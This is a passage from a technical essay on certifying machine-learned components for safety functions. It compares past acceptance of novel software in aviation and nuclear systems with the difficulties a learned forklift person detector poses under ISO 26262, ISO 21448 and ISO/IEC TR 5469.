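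The British regulator later made it a general policy to ask for two kinds of evidence. Its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) calls them "production excellence", which concerns how well the supplier developed the software, and "confidence building", which concerns independent checks of the result. The guide also covers limits on reliability claims and the use of diverse systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, assessed a much later reactor design and found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its computer platform. The applicant had a programme of remedial work, and ONR still relied on a hardware-based secondary protection system for diversity.

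### Object-oriented programming in aircraft software

In object-oriented programming, a programmer groups data and the routines that work on them into objects, and can define a new kind of object that inherits most of an old one. Suppose a cockpit program handles several kinds of sensor, each with its own routine called "read". With dynamic dispatch, the programmer writes one instruction, "read the sensor", and the computer picks the right routine while the program runs.

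In object-oriented programming, a single instruction can call any of several routines, depending on the object involved. This saves work, but someone reading the instruction can't tell which routine will run. DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, required developers to show that their tests had exercised the structure of the program, and it was unclear how to do this for an instruction with several possible destinations. Inheritance was also a problem because a new type of object takes over all the routines of the type it is based on, including some the aircraft never uses, while developers were expected to account for every piece of code.

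In the early 2000s the aviation industry saw object-oriented programming as novel and unproven, according to *DO-332*, a page from LDRA, which sells software testing tools. LDRA dates the first papers on the technique's problems to 2000 and 2002. They came from the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), through which aviation authorities in several countries coordinated their views on software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA then held workshops with industry. The workshops led to a handbook, which Gasperoni and Ruiz (2006) say was published in October 2004. AVSI, a research consortium made up mainly of Boeing and its major suppliers, wrote its own guide to certifying object-oriented software, with chapters on dynamic dispatch, inheritance and unused code.

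Developers had started to use object-oriented code in commercial airborne software while parts of its verification were still a concern, according to an FAA research handbook. A companion FAA report described adequate testing of dynamic dispatch as an active research area "with no definitive answer yet".

The standards body RTCA formally addressed the question in December 2011 by publishing *Object-Oriented Technology and Related Techniques Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-332. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Object-Oriented Technology and Related Techniques* (2012), says that it adds, modifies and deletes objectives of the main standard. Rapita Systems' *DO-332*, from another toolmaker, says the extra work required of developers includes planning how the program manages memory while it runs and how it handles exceptions, the errors that interrupt its normal course.

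For dynamic dispatch, the supplement gives developers three options. They may prove mathematically that each new object can stand in for the old one, run the old object's tests on the new one, or test every dispatching instruction with every routine it could reach. The last option needs no new theory. If a program contains 200 of these instructions and each can reach five routines, there are 1,000 combinations to test. Developers who find that too much testing can use dynamic dispatch less.

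The authorities never banned the technique, and developers accepted extra objectives in return for permission to use it on clear terms. The supplement came eleven years after the first CAST paper. No one had to install a second program written in an older style, which makes this case different from Sizewell B.

### Multi-core processors in aircraft

A multi-core processor has several cores that run programs at the same time and usually share memory. Two programs that never exchange data can still slow each other down when both need the memory. Aviation Today's *Interference Poses Biggest Challenge to Using Multicore Processors in Avionics* explains that engineers can predict during design the ordinary delays from resource sharing, but struggle to predict interference between supposedly independent programs.

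Jaenicke (2020), in *Avionics Multicore Processors Require Multicore Interference Mitigation*, wrote that multicore interference can increase a program's worst-case running time 8 to 13 times. He was writing for a company that sells an operating system to control the problem, so the figure may come from unfavourable cases. A flight control program that needs 2 milliseconds on its own and must finish within 20 would still meet its deadline if it took eight times as long (16 milliseconds), but would miss it at 13 times (26 milliseconds), even if every calculation were correct.

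CAST took up the problem in 2014 and revised its paper as CAST-32A, *Multi-core Processors* (2016). The revised paper carried a notice that it was not official policy or guidance from any authority, although representatives from the Americas, Europe and Asia had agreed on the text. Jaenicke counts ten objectives in it. Developers had to find the channels through which programs might interfere, reduce the interference and show that programs would still meet their deadlines. The paper also defined an ideal called robust time partitioning. As Green Hills Software quotes it, no program may use more than its allotted time on its core, whatever happens on the other cores.

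Green Hills, the company Jaenicke wrote for, claims that its operating system was part of the first certification under this paper. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency officially adopted the objectives in AMC 20-193, dated January 2022 according to Wind River (2024), a competitor of Green Hills. The American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), followed in January 2024. It describes "an acceptable means of compliance" with existing regulations and has no legal force of its own. After the first CAST paper, official acceptance took about eight years in Europe and ten in the United States.

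The authorities had a practical reason to set conditions for accepting multicore processors, because fast single-core processors were becoming harder to buy. Wind River lists this difficulty among the reasons for the change.

### What the four cases share

| | Emergency stops | Sizewell B | Object-oriented code | Multi-core processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main objection | Unpredictable failures, easy changes | One software fault in all channels | Unclear which routine will run | Programs delay each other |
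| Independent backup | Only for the final power cut | Yes, for the more frequent faults | Not required | Not required in every case |
| Limits on use or features | Must stop after any single failure | Modest reliability claim | Controls on memory and dispatch | Fixed limits on each program's time |
| Specific requirements | 2002 exception | Inspectorate's published requirements | DO-332 | AMC 20-193 |
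| Approximate time | 30 years | At least 6 years | 11 years | 8 to 10 years |

Every column has some limit on use or features and a set of requirements written for the technology. In each case someone turned a general distrust into requirements that a developer could meet and an assessor could check. This was hard because the people writing them first had to understand how the technology went wrong. Aviation's two lists also started as papers without official force, so developers could try them on real projects before the authorities committed to them.

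Independent backups are less common than the Sizewell case suggests. A backup was justified where the objection was that nobody could bound the chance of a hidden mistake. For multi-core processors, the worry was timing, and developers could address much of it directly by controlling access to shared memory.

The times to acceptance are hard to compare. Sizewell B was one installation whose owner could negotiate with one regulator, while the other cases needed rules for a whole industry. The starting points also differ, because it is usually unclear when a technology first met an objection.

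All four of these technologies also succeeded, so they can't show how often doubtful technologies gain acceptance. IEC's 2010 edition still advised against dynamic reconfiguration from SIL 2 upwards, for example, as the 1997 draft had. That resistance to relay replacements faded therefore doesn't show that resistance to learned components will fade too.

### Does the comparison hold for learned components?

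In each of the four cases, the technology added one kind of uncertainty, but engineers could still write down what the software should do and inspect how it did it. At Sizewell B, they could state the pressure at which the reactor must shut down, and Ward's analysis could check the program against that kind of statement. A tool can list the possible destinations of an object-oriented instruction. On a multi-core processor, engineers can still state a program's deadline in milliseconds.

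The forklift's detector lacks both advantages. Its engineers can write "brake for people", but they can't turn this into a complete rule about pixel values, so the detector has no detailed specification. They also can't match its weights to the lines of a requirement. An analyst could use methods like those used at Sizewell B to confirm that the truck's computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but she still wouldn't know whether the truck will detect a person crouching behind a pallet.

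The conditions in NFPA 79 specify what a controller must do after a single failure, and the computer that runs the detector can meet them. But when the detector misses someone, every component is working, so no failure triggers the safe shutdown.

A supporter of learned components could reply that the older technologies were less transparent than this account suggests. Processor makers keep much of their internal design secret, so engineers often have to find interference by measuring it. The reliability claim for Sizewell B also depended on judgement about common-mode failures that no one could calculate from the program. These cases show that assessors can accept a component they only partly understand.

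But the engineers who measured interference had a precise limit to measure against. They could also create worse conditions than the aircraft would ever meet, by filling the other cores with programs that only compete for memory. If the flight control program meets its deadline under those conditions, the engineers have a strong argument that it will meet it in flight. Engineers testing the detector can collect dark, crowded or otherwise difficult scenes, but they don't know which scene is hardest for it, and it may fail on one that looks easy to a person.

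Several lessons still apply because they never depended on reading the software. Nuclear Electric made its task easier by claiming less for the computer, and a warehouse owner can likewise rely less on the detector, for example by adding a conventional scanner beside it. The owner can also restrict where the truck drives and how fast, so that it meets fewer people and can do less harm. The division between production excellence and confidence building also applies. One team can document how it collected the photographs and trained the model, and a second team that had no part in the training can test the model with its own photographs.

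The check on Sizewell B's memory chips would work almost unchanged for a machine-learned model. Before a truck enters service, a technician can compare a digital fingerprint of its model's weights with the fingerprint of the model that the assessors approved. This doesn't show whether the model is good, but it prevents the simple and serious mistake of testing one version and installing another.

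A list of requirements specific to the technology should also help, if its writers know enough about the technology. For object-oriented code, they could go through the language features and ask how each might affect a test or a review. A list for learned components can start with known problems, such as mislabelled photographs and situations missing from the training data. But there is no equivalent of a language manual for checking that the list is complete, so its users would need to keep adding to it as new kinds of failure appear.

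The long time that acceptance took may be the hardest part of this history to repeat with machine-learned components. Inheritance and dynamic dispatch worked in much the same way in 2011 as in 2000, so what the authorities learned in the first workshops was still useful for the final supplement. The designs of learned components change far faster, so requirements for one kind of neural network could be out of date before a committee approves them. Requirements for how a company gathers its data, tests the result and limits its use would probably last longer.

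## Which assumptions of the standards does a learned component break?

In the reactor example, an assessor could trace the high-pressure trip from its requirement to its test record because each development step refines the previous one and someone can check the refinement. The forklift's detector breaks this chain at almost every step, although some of these breaks would occur even if programmers had written the detector by hand.

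### Nobody can write a complete specification of a person

The forklift must stop before it reaches a person, so the next step would be to define a person precisely enough for a programmer. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows how such definitions fail for pedestrians. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses someone in a wheelchair. A rule that accepts anything less than 8 feet tall includes almost every pedestrian, but it also includes dustbins. More detailed rules don't solve the problem, because the computer receives pixels, and a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a person is.

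Training photographs replace the missing specification, but they cover much less. The rule "trip when two of the three transmitters read high" defines the correct output for every combination of readings, including untested ones, whereas a set of 300,000 photographs defines it only for those 300,000 images. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report, concludes that a specification made of data will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption that an image between two training images will get an answer between theirs.

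Sometimes a simpler requirement avoids the problem. Salay and Czarnecki point out that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be specified precisely and met with conventional sensors and programming. They propose requiring developers to use a programmed component wherever one can do the job acceptably. A laser scanner would be enough if the forklift could stop for everything in its path, but it has to drive up to pallets, so it needs to tell a pallet from a person crouching beside one.

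Engineers can also specify part of what the detector should do. For example, its answer should not change if a person moves one pixel to the right in the image. They can test the detector against this rule and use it to produce more training images. A height limit can catch some false alarms while the truck is running. Misses are harder to catch this way, because the rule would have to recognise people the detector overlooked, and nobody knows how to write one that covers everybody.

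### Engineers can't trace a requirement into the network

An assessor can find out how the reactor software handles high pressure by reading the lines that compare the transmitters. The detector has no lines, routine or group of weights dedicated to the requirement to stop for crouching people. Many coding rules also don't apply to weights. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes helps people read a program, but weights don't have meaningful names.

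Reviewers therefore cannot use walk-throughs or inspections, in which people read a design and look for mistakes. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a readable model would allow such a review even without a specification. Everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer would notice bad logic.

The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A colleague reviewing code would object to the rule "if the ground is white, answer bear", but nobody can spot that rule by reading a model's weights. The forklift's detector might similarly have learned to look for high-visibility vests, and so miss a visitor in a dark coat.

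Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a steering network that responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, as its designers would have hoped. But it also notes that nobody had proven such methods complete enough for traceability, and that designers mainly used them to improve networks rather than to support safety assessments. If a tool highlights the vest in 100 photographs, the engineers have found a problem worth fixing, but if it never does, they still don't know what the detector relies on in other photographs.

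### Code coverage is almost complete after one photograph

Testers of conventional software measure how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. If no test reached the branch that handles an invalid pressure signal, the testers know to add one that does.

The code that runs a typical network does much the same arithmetic with the weights for every image, so a single photograph of an empty aisle exercises nearly all of it. Testers can therefore reach almost full code coverage without testing the detector on any image that contains a person.

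Researchers have tried counting neurons instead, which are the network's small computing units. As *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains the measure, a set of tests has full neuron coverage if every hidden unit has a positive value for at least one input. This is also too easy to achieve. Suppose each unit is positive for half of all images, and the testers pick images at random. After *n* images, the average share of units covered is

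1 − (½)ⁿ

which is already 99.9% for ten images. In experiments for *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two images were enough to cover every neuron of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers could still find faulty behaviour after reaching full coverage.

Others have proposed finer measures, such as how much of each neuron's range the tests exercise. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concluded that it was still not well understood which of them, if any, can show that a network has been well tested.

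### Similar images can get different answers

If the reactor must trip at 10 bar, an engineer tests the software just below and just above that pressure. She doesn't need to test 10.2 and 10.3 bar separately, because she can see that the program compares the pressure with a single number.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to networks. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), networks are powerful because they can approximate very complicated relationships between input and output, but this also means that a slight change in the input can significantly change the output. Researchers study this by deliberately altering images until a network gets them wrong. The National Academies report that on RobustBench, a well-known test of this kind, networks have not achieved much more than 70% accuracy on the altered images.

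This result shows that a correct answer for one photograph doesn't guarantee a correct answer for a nearly identical one. It doesn't mean that the forklift would miss 30% of people, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change, whereas changes caused by dust and shadows aren't chosen to produce errors. Mathematical methods can guarantee that an answer stays correct under some restricted kinds of change, but according to the National Academies they don't scale to large networks.

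Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, every failed software test is also serious, whatever the integrity level. Salay and Czarnecki explain that programmers can eliminate any software error on a known input, whereas nobody can eliminate random hardware failures. A learned component normally gets some test images wrong, and retraining it on those images may change its answers on others. Engineers must therefore accept some error rate, as they do with hardware, although the learned component's errors are systematic rather than random.

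### Training can sacrifice rare situations

Training usually aims to minimize the average error. Suppose 50 people are crouching in an invented set of 100,000 photographs, each showing one person in a warehouse. Detector A finds everyone who is standing and misses everyone who is crouching, so it is right 99.95% of the time. Detector B misses one person in 1,000 whatever their posture, so it is right 99.9% of the time. A has the better score, but a truck that relies on it will run over anyone who crouches in its path and doesn't notice it coming.

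The National Academies describe this as a general tendency of statistical learning, which gives worse results on rare cases in exchange for better results on common ones. The error rate then rises if the rare cases become more common. This often happens to medical imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install at a hospital with different patients. In the warehouse, it might happen if the owner starts storing small goods on the bottom shelves.

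Engineers can respond by setting a separate accuracy target for each situation and collecting enough photographs to meet it. Detector A would fail the target for crouching people. But engineers can set that target only if they think of crouching people first, and the National Academies warn that developers can't check before deployment whether their data include every important kind of variation.

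### What engineers can still develop conventionally

The standards' assumptions still hold for most of the forklift. The brakes, the braking controller, the computer that runs the detector and the program that resizes each image for the network are all ordinary engineering. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, makes the same distinction. It applies ISO/PAS 8800, a newer automotive document on AI, to the model itself, and ISO 26262 to any conventional program that prepares the model's input, even if that program belongs to the AI system.

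The training program is also ordinary code. If a mistake in it swapped the height and width of the boxes that annotators drew around people, a colleague could find it by reading the program, and a test with three photographs would reveal it. Engineers can also follow a strict standard when developing the software that multiplies the weights, although *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cautions that existing software verification tools struggle with the scale and complexity of network code.

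Learned components don't break the analysis of consequences either. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that they can have faults specific to machine learning, such as a bad training set, but no new failure modes. A faulty learned component gives a wrong output for some input, as most faulty software does. The forklift's engineers can therefore work out what happens when the detector misses someone, even if they don't know why it missed them.

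### How much of ISO 26262 applies?

Salay and colleagues went through the software part of ISO 26262, which specifies 75 development techniques. The standard recommends them more or less strongly depending on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only for individual software units and would connect these with conventional code. This left 34 techniques to assess, which they sorted into three groups:

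- Some apply directly. Many of these treat the component as a closed box, such as testing values at the edge of a permitted range. Deliberately damaging the component also works, for example by changing weights at random to see how the rest of the system copes.
- Some need adapting, such as the walk-through.
- Some make sense only for program code, such as the rule about variable names.

About 40% fell into the last group. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where safety depends less on them.

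In *Organization of machine learning based product development*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) interpret the same analysis more hopefully, as showing that developers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques. They also say its main weakness is that it doesn't cover how well those techniques work against the new kinds of fault. A technique may be applicable but achieve very little, as is the case with neuron coverage. Each technique also counts equally toward the 70%, although losing design review matters much more than losing the rule about variable names.

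Salay and Czarnecki had already refined the count in 2018. They listed 83 methods and gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. They then calculated how much would remain if developers lacked either a specification or a model they could read.

| Condition | Remaining design verification | Remaining testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 50% | 52% |
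| A specification, but an unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

The forklift's detector has neither a complete specification nor a model that people can read. At most 26% of the design verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can still be used without both, though a partial specification would recover some of the rest. Much of the later debate concerns testing because being unable to read the model rules out most reviews and analyses but hardly affects tests.

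The 2017 paper recommended several changes to the standard. The standard should recognise hazards that arise from the interaction between people and automation even when nothing malfunctions. It should require a full specification where one is possible and otherwise accept a partial one, together with requirements for the training data and ways to tolerate errors. It should discourage end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because such a system has no stable parts to assess separately. Finally, it should describe techniques by their purpose, for example by requiring "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of forbidding programmers to reuse a variable name. This would also help developers who use less common programming languages.

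Radlak and colleagues preferred to add the missing material about data and training to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. Car makers and their suppliers know these documents, and a separate standard might contradict them.

### Why ISO 21448 covers hazards with nothing broken

ISO 26262 assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended, and deals with faults that make the vehicle do something else. But when the forklift's detector misses a crouching person, the camera, computer and program may all be working as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with this kind of case in road vehicles. Its introduction says that the causes it covers, such as failing to perceive the surroundings correctly, are particularly relevant to machine learning.

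The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means the designers left something out of their description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency means the system can't do something well enough. Neither causes harm until a triggering condition occurs. The detector's weakness with crouching people is a performance insufficiency, and somebody crouching in the truck's path is the triggering condition.

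Nolte and colleagues give an example of an insufficiency of specification. An automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The car is going too fast to stop because its designers never specified that hidden areas might contain people. A better camera wouldn't help, because the parked vehicles block its view. The designers have to add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and make the car slow down near them.

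A frozen detector's misses already count as systematic failures under IEC 61508, so functional insufficiency may not be a new concept. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures. A team looks for an ordinary systematic fault by comparing the program with its specification, but to find a functional insufficiency it has to search for situations in which the specification or the system's abilities fall short. The team then improves the system or restricts its use, and keeps watching for incidents after release.

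The ISO standard excludes functions such as airbags, for which well-established and trusted methods exist, so it supplements conventional functional safety.

ISO 21448 also addresses part of the 2017 criticism, because it covers inattentive drivers and drivers who wrongly think the automation is on. ISO 26262 changed less. Salay and colleagues analysed the 2011 edition, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still describes the 2018 edition as "fault-oriented". ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as an addition to the two older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that it shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tools.

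The 2025 framework also identifies a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been turned into measurable targets for the AI component. This took a single division for the forklift, using an invented number of encounters, but there is no agreed method for a car that drives itself in traffic. In October 2025, ISO also marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision.

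### What is really different about AI?

Nolte and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties engineers blame on AI come from the open world in which automated vehicles operate, where designers can't foresee every situation. The pedestrian behind the parked van is a problem for any automated car, however its makers programmed it. The difficulties specific to AI are that nobody can follow how the model reaches its answer, that small changes in the input can have large effects, and that safety depends on properties of a dataset, such as correct labels.

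The distinction is clearer if the warehouse has a third option, a person detector that programmers wrote by hand using rules about shapes and movement.

| Assumption | Pressure trip | Hand-written person detector | Learned person detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify all the required behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Designers can foresee nearly every situation | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers can trace a wrong answer to a rule | Yes | Usually, with effort | No |
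| Code coverage reveals which rules the tests missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour is independent of example data | Yes | Only partly, if programmers tuned it on examples | No |

The assumptions in the first two rows would fail even without machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* supports this view. Its statistical testing methods largely apply whatever the technology, although machine learning needs extra care because a model can learn accidental details of its training data.

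Nolte and colleagues' position paper contains an argument and a hypothetical case study, but no measurements. Their distinction also doesn't make the forklift easier to approve, because engineers choose machine learning mostly for tasks they can't fully specify, so the two kinds of difficulty usually occur together. But it does help engineers decide what to fix. If the detector's designers forgot that people may step out from behind a rack, a more transparent network won't solve the problem, but a lower speed limit near racks might.

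### Are neural networks non-deterministic?

Once its weights are frozen, the forklift's detector makes no random choices and is not retrained. This answers a reason people often give for calling neural networks unsuitable for safety functions, which is that they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The objection does hold for some uses, since a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, and training can produce a different model each time, even from the same data.

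Rounding is a subtler cause of non-determinism. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and a parallel processor may add the numbers in a different order each time. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* states that parallel execution "always introduces non-determinism in the results".

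A learned component does not always break the assumption that the same input gives the same output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports on 2025 work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most of the variation in one large language model's outputs to the way servers group requests. The size of the group affected the order in which numbers were added, and so the output. With software that removed this effect, the model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The first version of the software processed about 61.5% fewer requests in a given time, and another team later reduced the loss to about 34%.

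*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists six obstacles to repeating a network's output exactly, with a method for removing each. One option is to calculate with whole numbers, which computers can add exactly in any order unless a total becomes too large to store. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a whole-number system that gives identical results on different hardware. Exact repetition is easier on the forklift than on a public server, because the forklift uses one type of computer and can process its images in groups of a fixed size. Any rounding differences that remain would matter only when the detector's score is extremely close to the braking threshold.

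The main difficulty is that the detector's behaviour is hard to predict, even though it always gives the same answer to the same image. If the truck hits someone, engineers can replay the recorded images and get the same miss, which is very useful for an investigation. But the truck will never receive exactly those images again, because the light, the dust and the electrical noise in the camera will be slightly different, and repeatability alone doesn't show how the detector will respond to the new images.

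### Is conventional software of the same size fully understood?

The opposite mistake is to compare learned components with an ideal of conventional software that large programs don't meet. A reviewer who reads 150 lines an hour for 1,700 hours a year would need 39 years to read a program of ten million lines. Nobody fully understands such a program, and Nolte and colleagues note that systems with many interacting parts are themselves a source of uncertainty. Salay and Czarnecki point out that conventional software also has an error rate, because programmers make mistakes. ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to keep that rate acceptably low and doesn't focus on measuring it.

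An engineer can understand the part of a conventional program she needs without understanding the whole. To learn when the program applies the brakes, she can find the braking routine, see what calls it, and ignore the code that draws the driver's display. An assessor's spot checks also depend on being able to examine one part at a time. A learned detector with ten million weights can't be examined this way, because its answer about one person may depend on weights throughout the network.

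Safety engineers also normally try to avoid large software. ISO 26262, for example, restricts the size of software components. One person can read the reactor's trip logic in an afternoon. The conventional software alternative to a learned detector in a safety function is usually closer in size to that trip logic than to a program of ten million lines.

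## What do the standards and regulations now allow?

IEC 61508's technique tables contain one entry about artificial intelligence, which safety engineers often cite as advice against using AI above SIL 1. The entry is in Table A.2 of the 2010 software part, which grades methods for designing a program's architecture. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may restrict much less than people think.

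### What does the 2010 entry restrict?

Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post from about 2018, takes the broad reading, under which AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and there is no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The post lists complexity among the main objections to AI and adds that non-determinism is hard to accept in a safety function. Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI at all.

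The wording supports a narrower reading. The entries around it in the table are ways for a running program to handle faults, such as error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation, returning to an earlier state, and dynamic reconfiguration. The standard's description of the techniques, as Analog Devices quotes it, mentions AI-based systems that support "supervisory actions" in diverse channels of a system. An example would be a program that detects a failing pump and finds a way to keep the plant running without it. The forklift's detector doesn't correct faults, so on this reading the entry doesn't apply to it.

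ISO/IEC TR 5469, a later technical report, also fits the narrow reading better. An annex goes through the technique tables row by row and marks most methods as applicable to AI. For the fault-correction row, it lists the requirement only as under review. If that row had ruled out all AI, there would have been little point in going through the others.

Even if the entry is read broadly, Lundteigen's own explanation is that a developer may still use a "not recommended" method but should justify the choice, as with other departures from the tables.

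The narrow reading is more convincing, but it doesn't help the forklift's builder much, because the main obstacle in the 2010 edition is the rest of the standard. Lundteigen lists properties that the standard calls for in safety software and that a trained system can hardly provide: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. A builder who persuades the assessor that the AI entry is irrelevant still has to demonstrate all of these.

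### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and advice but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

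The report's classification has two parts. The technology class depends on how far existing methods can deal with the AI:

- Class I: developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards don't work, and nobody knows a set of methods that would fill the gap.

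The usage level describes what the AI does. The table below combines the report's levels with invented examples from the forklift.

| Usage level | Example on the forklift | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: in the safety system, can make automatic decisions | The detector that triggers the brakes | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| A2: in the safety system, can't make automatic decisions | A learned check that reports a dirty lens | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
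| B1: used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the braking program | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| B2: used only in development, no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| C: outside the safety function, with an indirect effect | A route planner that avoids busy aisles | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
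| D: outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A stock counter on an isolated part of the computer | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The additional requirements differ by level, so the dirty-lens check doesn't necessarily need as much evidence as the detector, even though their entries in the Class II column are identical. From A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it enters service. Only the isolated stock counter may keep learning during use.

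According to a note in the report, Level C includes AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. Suppose the route planner reduces the forklift's encounters with people from ten per hour to one. The SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would then allow the detector to miss one encounter in a million instead of one in ten million. But if the builder uses this relaxed target and the planner fails, the truck meets ten people an hour again, and the rate of dangerous failures rises to ten times the limit. To keep the planner at Level C, the builder should design the detector for ten encounters per hour, without relying on the planner to reduce them.

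### Which class is the forklift's detector?

The detector's parts belong to different classes. According to TR 5469, developers can use ordinary methods to review the C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic, which makes those libraries Class I. The deep-learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

A learned model can still be Class I if people can understand and check the result. Suppose engineers record the forklift's speed *v* and stopping distance *d* in 200 braking tests, and a training program finds the relationship

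*d* = 0.25 × *v*²

with the distance in metres and the speed in metres per second. They can compare this with the formula from physics, in which the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The learned number corresponds to a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which they can measure separately. The number came from data, but engineers can review it like any other constant in the program.

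No such check is available for the detector's millions of weights. The detector belongs in Class II if its builder can name the properties it needs and find methods that achieve them, and in Class III otherwise. The report recommends doing this separately for three stages: collecting the data, training the model and using the model. For the forklift, one desirable property of the data would be coverage of every posture people take in a warehouse, and a possible method would be to collect photographs of each posture on a list. The builder then needs criteria for accepting the result at each stage, and an overall argument that these criteria fit a general standard of acceptable risk, such as ALARP.

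The report also gives a partial answer to the problem of specifying a person, drawn from IEC 61496. This standard for protective sensors defines person detection by what the sensor must measure, whatever the underlying software. For example, a set number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. A builder could require a cylinder of a given size at 4 metres to produce at least 50 distance readings, each correct to within 5 centimetres. Such a requirement is precise and easy to test, but, like a laser scanner, it doesn't distinguish a pallet from a crouching person.

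In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, criticised both parts of the classification while the report was still a draft. It objected that the usage levels don't account for how dangerous the application is. A detector on a toy-sized delivery cart and one on a five-tonne truck are both A1 if they can trigger the brakes. It also objected that the technology classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, although the report was written because those standards lacked rules for AI. KAN would have preferred classes based on features of the technology, such as its complexity.

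The published definitions still have these weaknesses. The missing risk assessment matters less, since the forklift's SIL already reflects the danger. The definition of the classes is a bigger problem, because two competent assessors can disagree about whether the known methods are good enough and put the same detector in different classes. An unchanged detector could also move from Class III to Class II because researchers publish a better test, so the class describes the available evidence and is not a fixed property of the model.

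### Does TR 5469 fit adaptive control?

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objected that the report describes only one way of using AI in a safety system. He said it divides an AI system into a store of knowledge, which he calls an oracle, and an ordinary algorithm that consults the oracle. Engineers could then check the algorithm with existing methods, and only the oracle would pose difficulties.

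The forklift mostly fits this description. The detector detects whether a person is ahead, and a conventional controller determines whether to brake. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a learned component helps to steer the machine and may keep changing while it does. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost the use of some control surfaces, for example through battle damage.

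The network in such a system is part of the controller and, without being queried, outputs commands to move a control surface or change the thrust. Sensors measure the aircraft's resulting movement and send the measurements back to the controller. Ladkin concluded that the report's architecture doesn't describe this loop and that the report's advice therefore doesn't cover the safety of adaptive controllers.

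Ladkin quotes wording that differs from the published text, which weakens part of his argument. In his quotation, a "model" holds the knowledge and an "algorithm" uses it. In the published version, the parameters hold the knowledge, the model computes with them, and safety depends on both. Ladkin also relies on the contrast between predictions and commands, but he acknowledges that the report mentions a prediction only as an example of an output.

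His main objection still applies after these changes. TR 5469 states in a note that its diagram of the three stages doesn't show feedback loops for AI that is tightly bound into decisions or that changes the real-world situation. The classification also requires learning to end before use at every level except D, so it excludes a controller that adapts in flight. If the forklift's builder replaced the detector and the braking controller with one network that drove the truck and learned from each shift, TR 5469 would offer little help.

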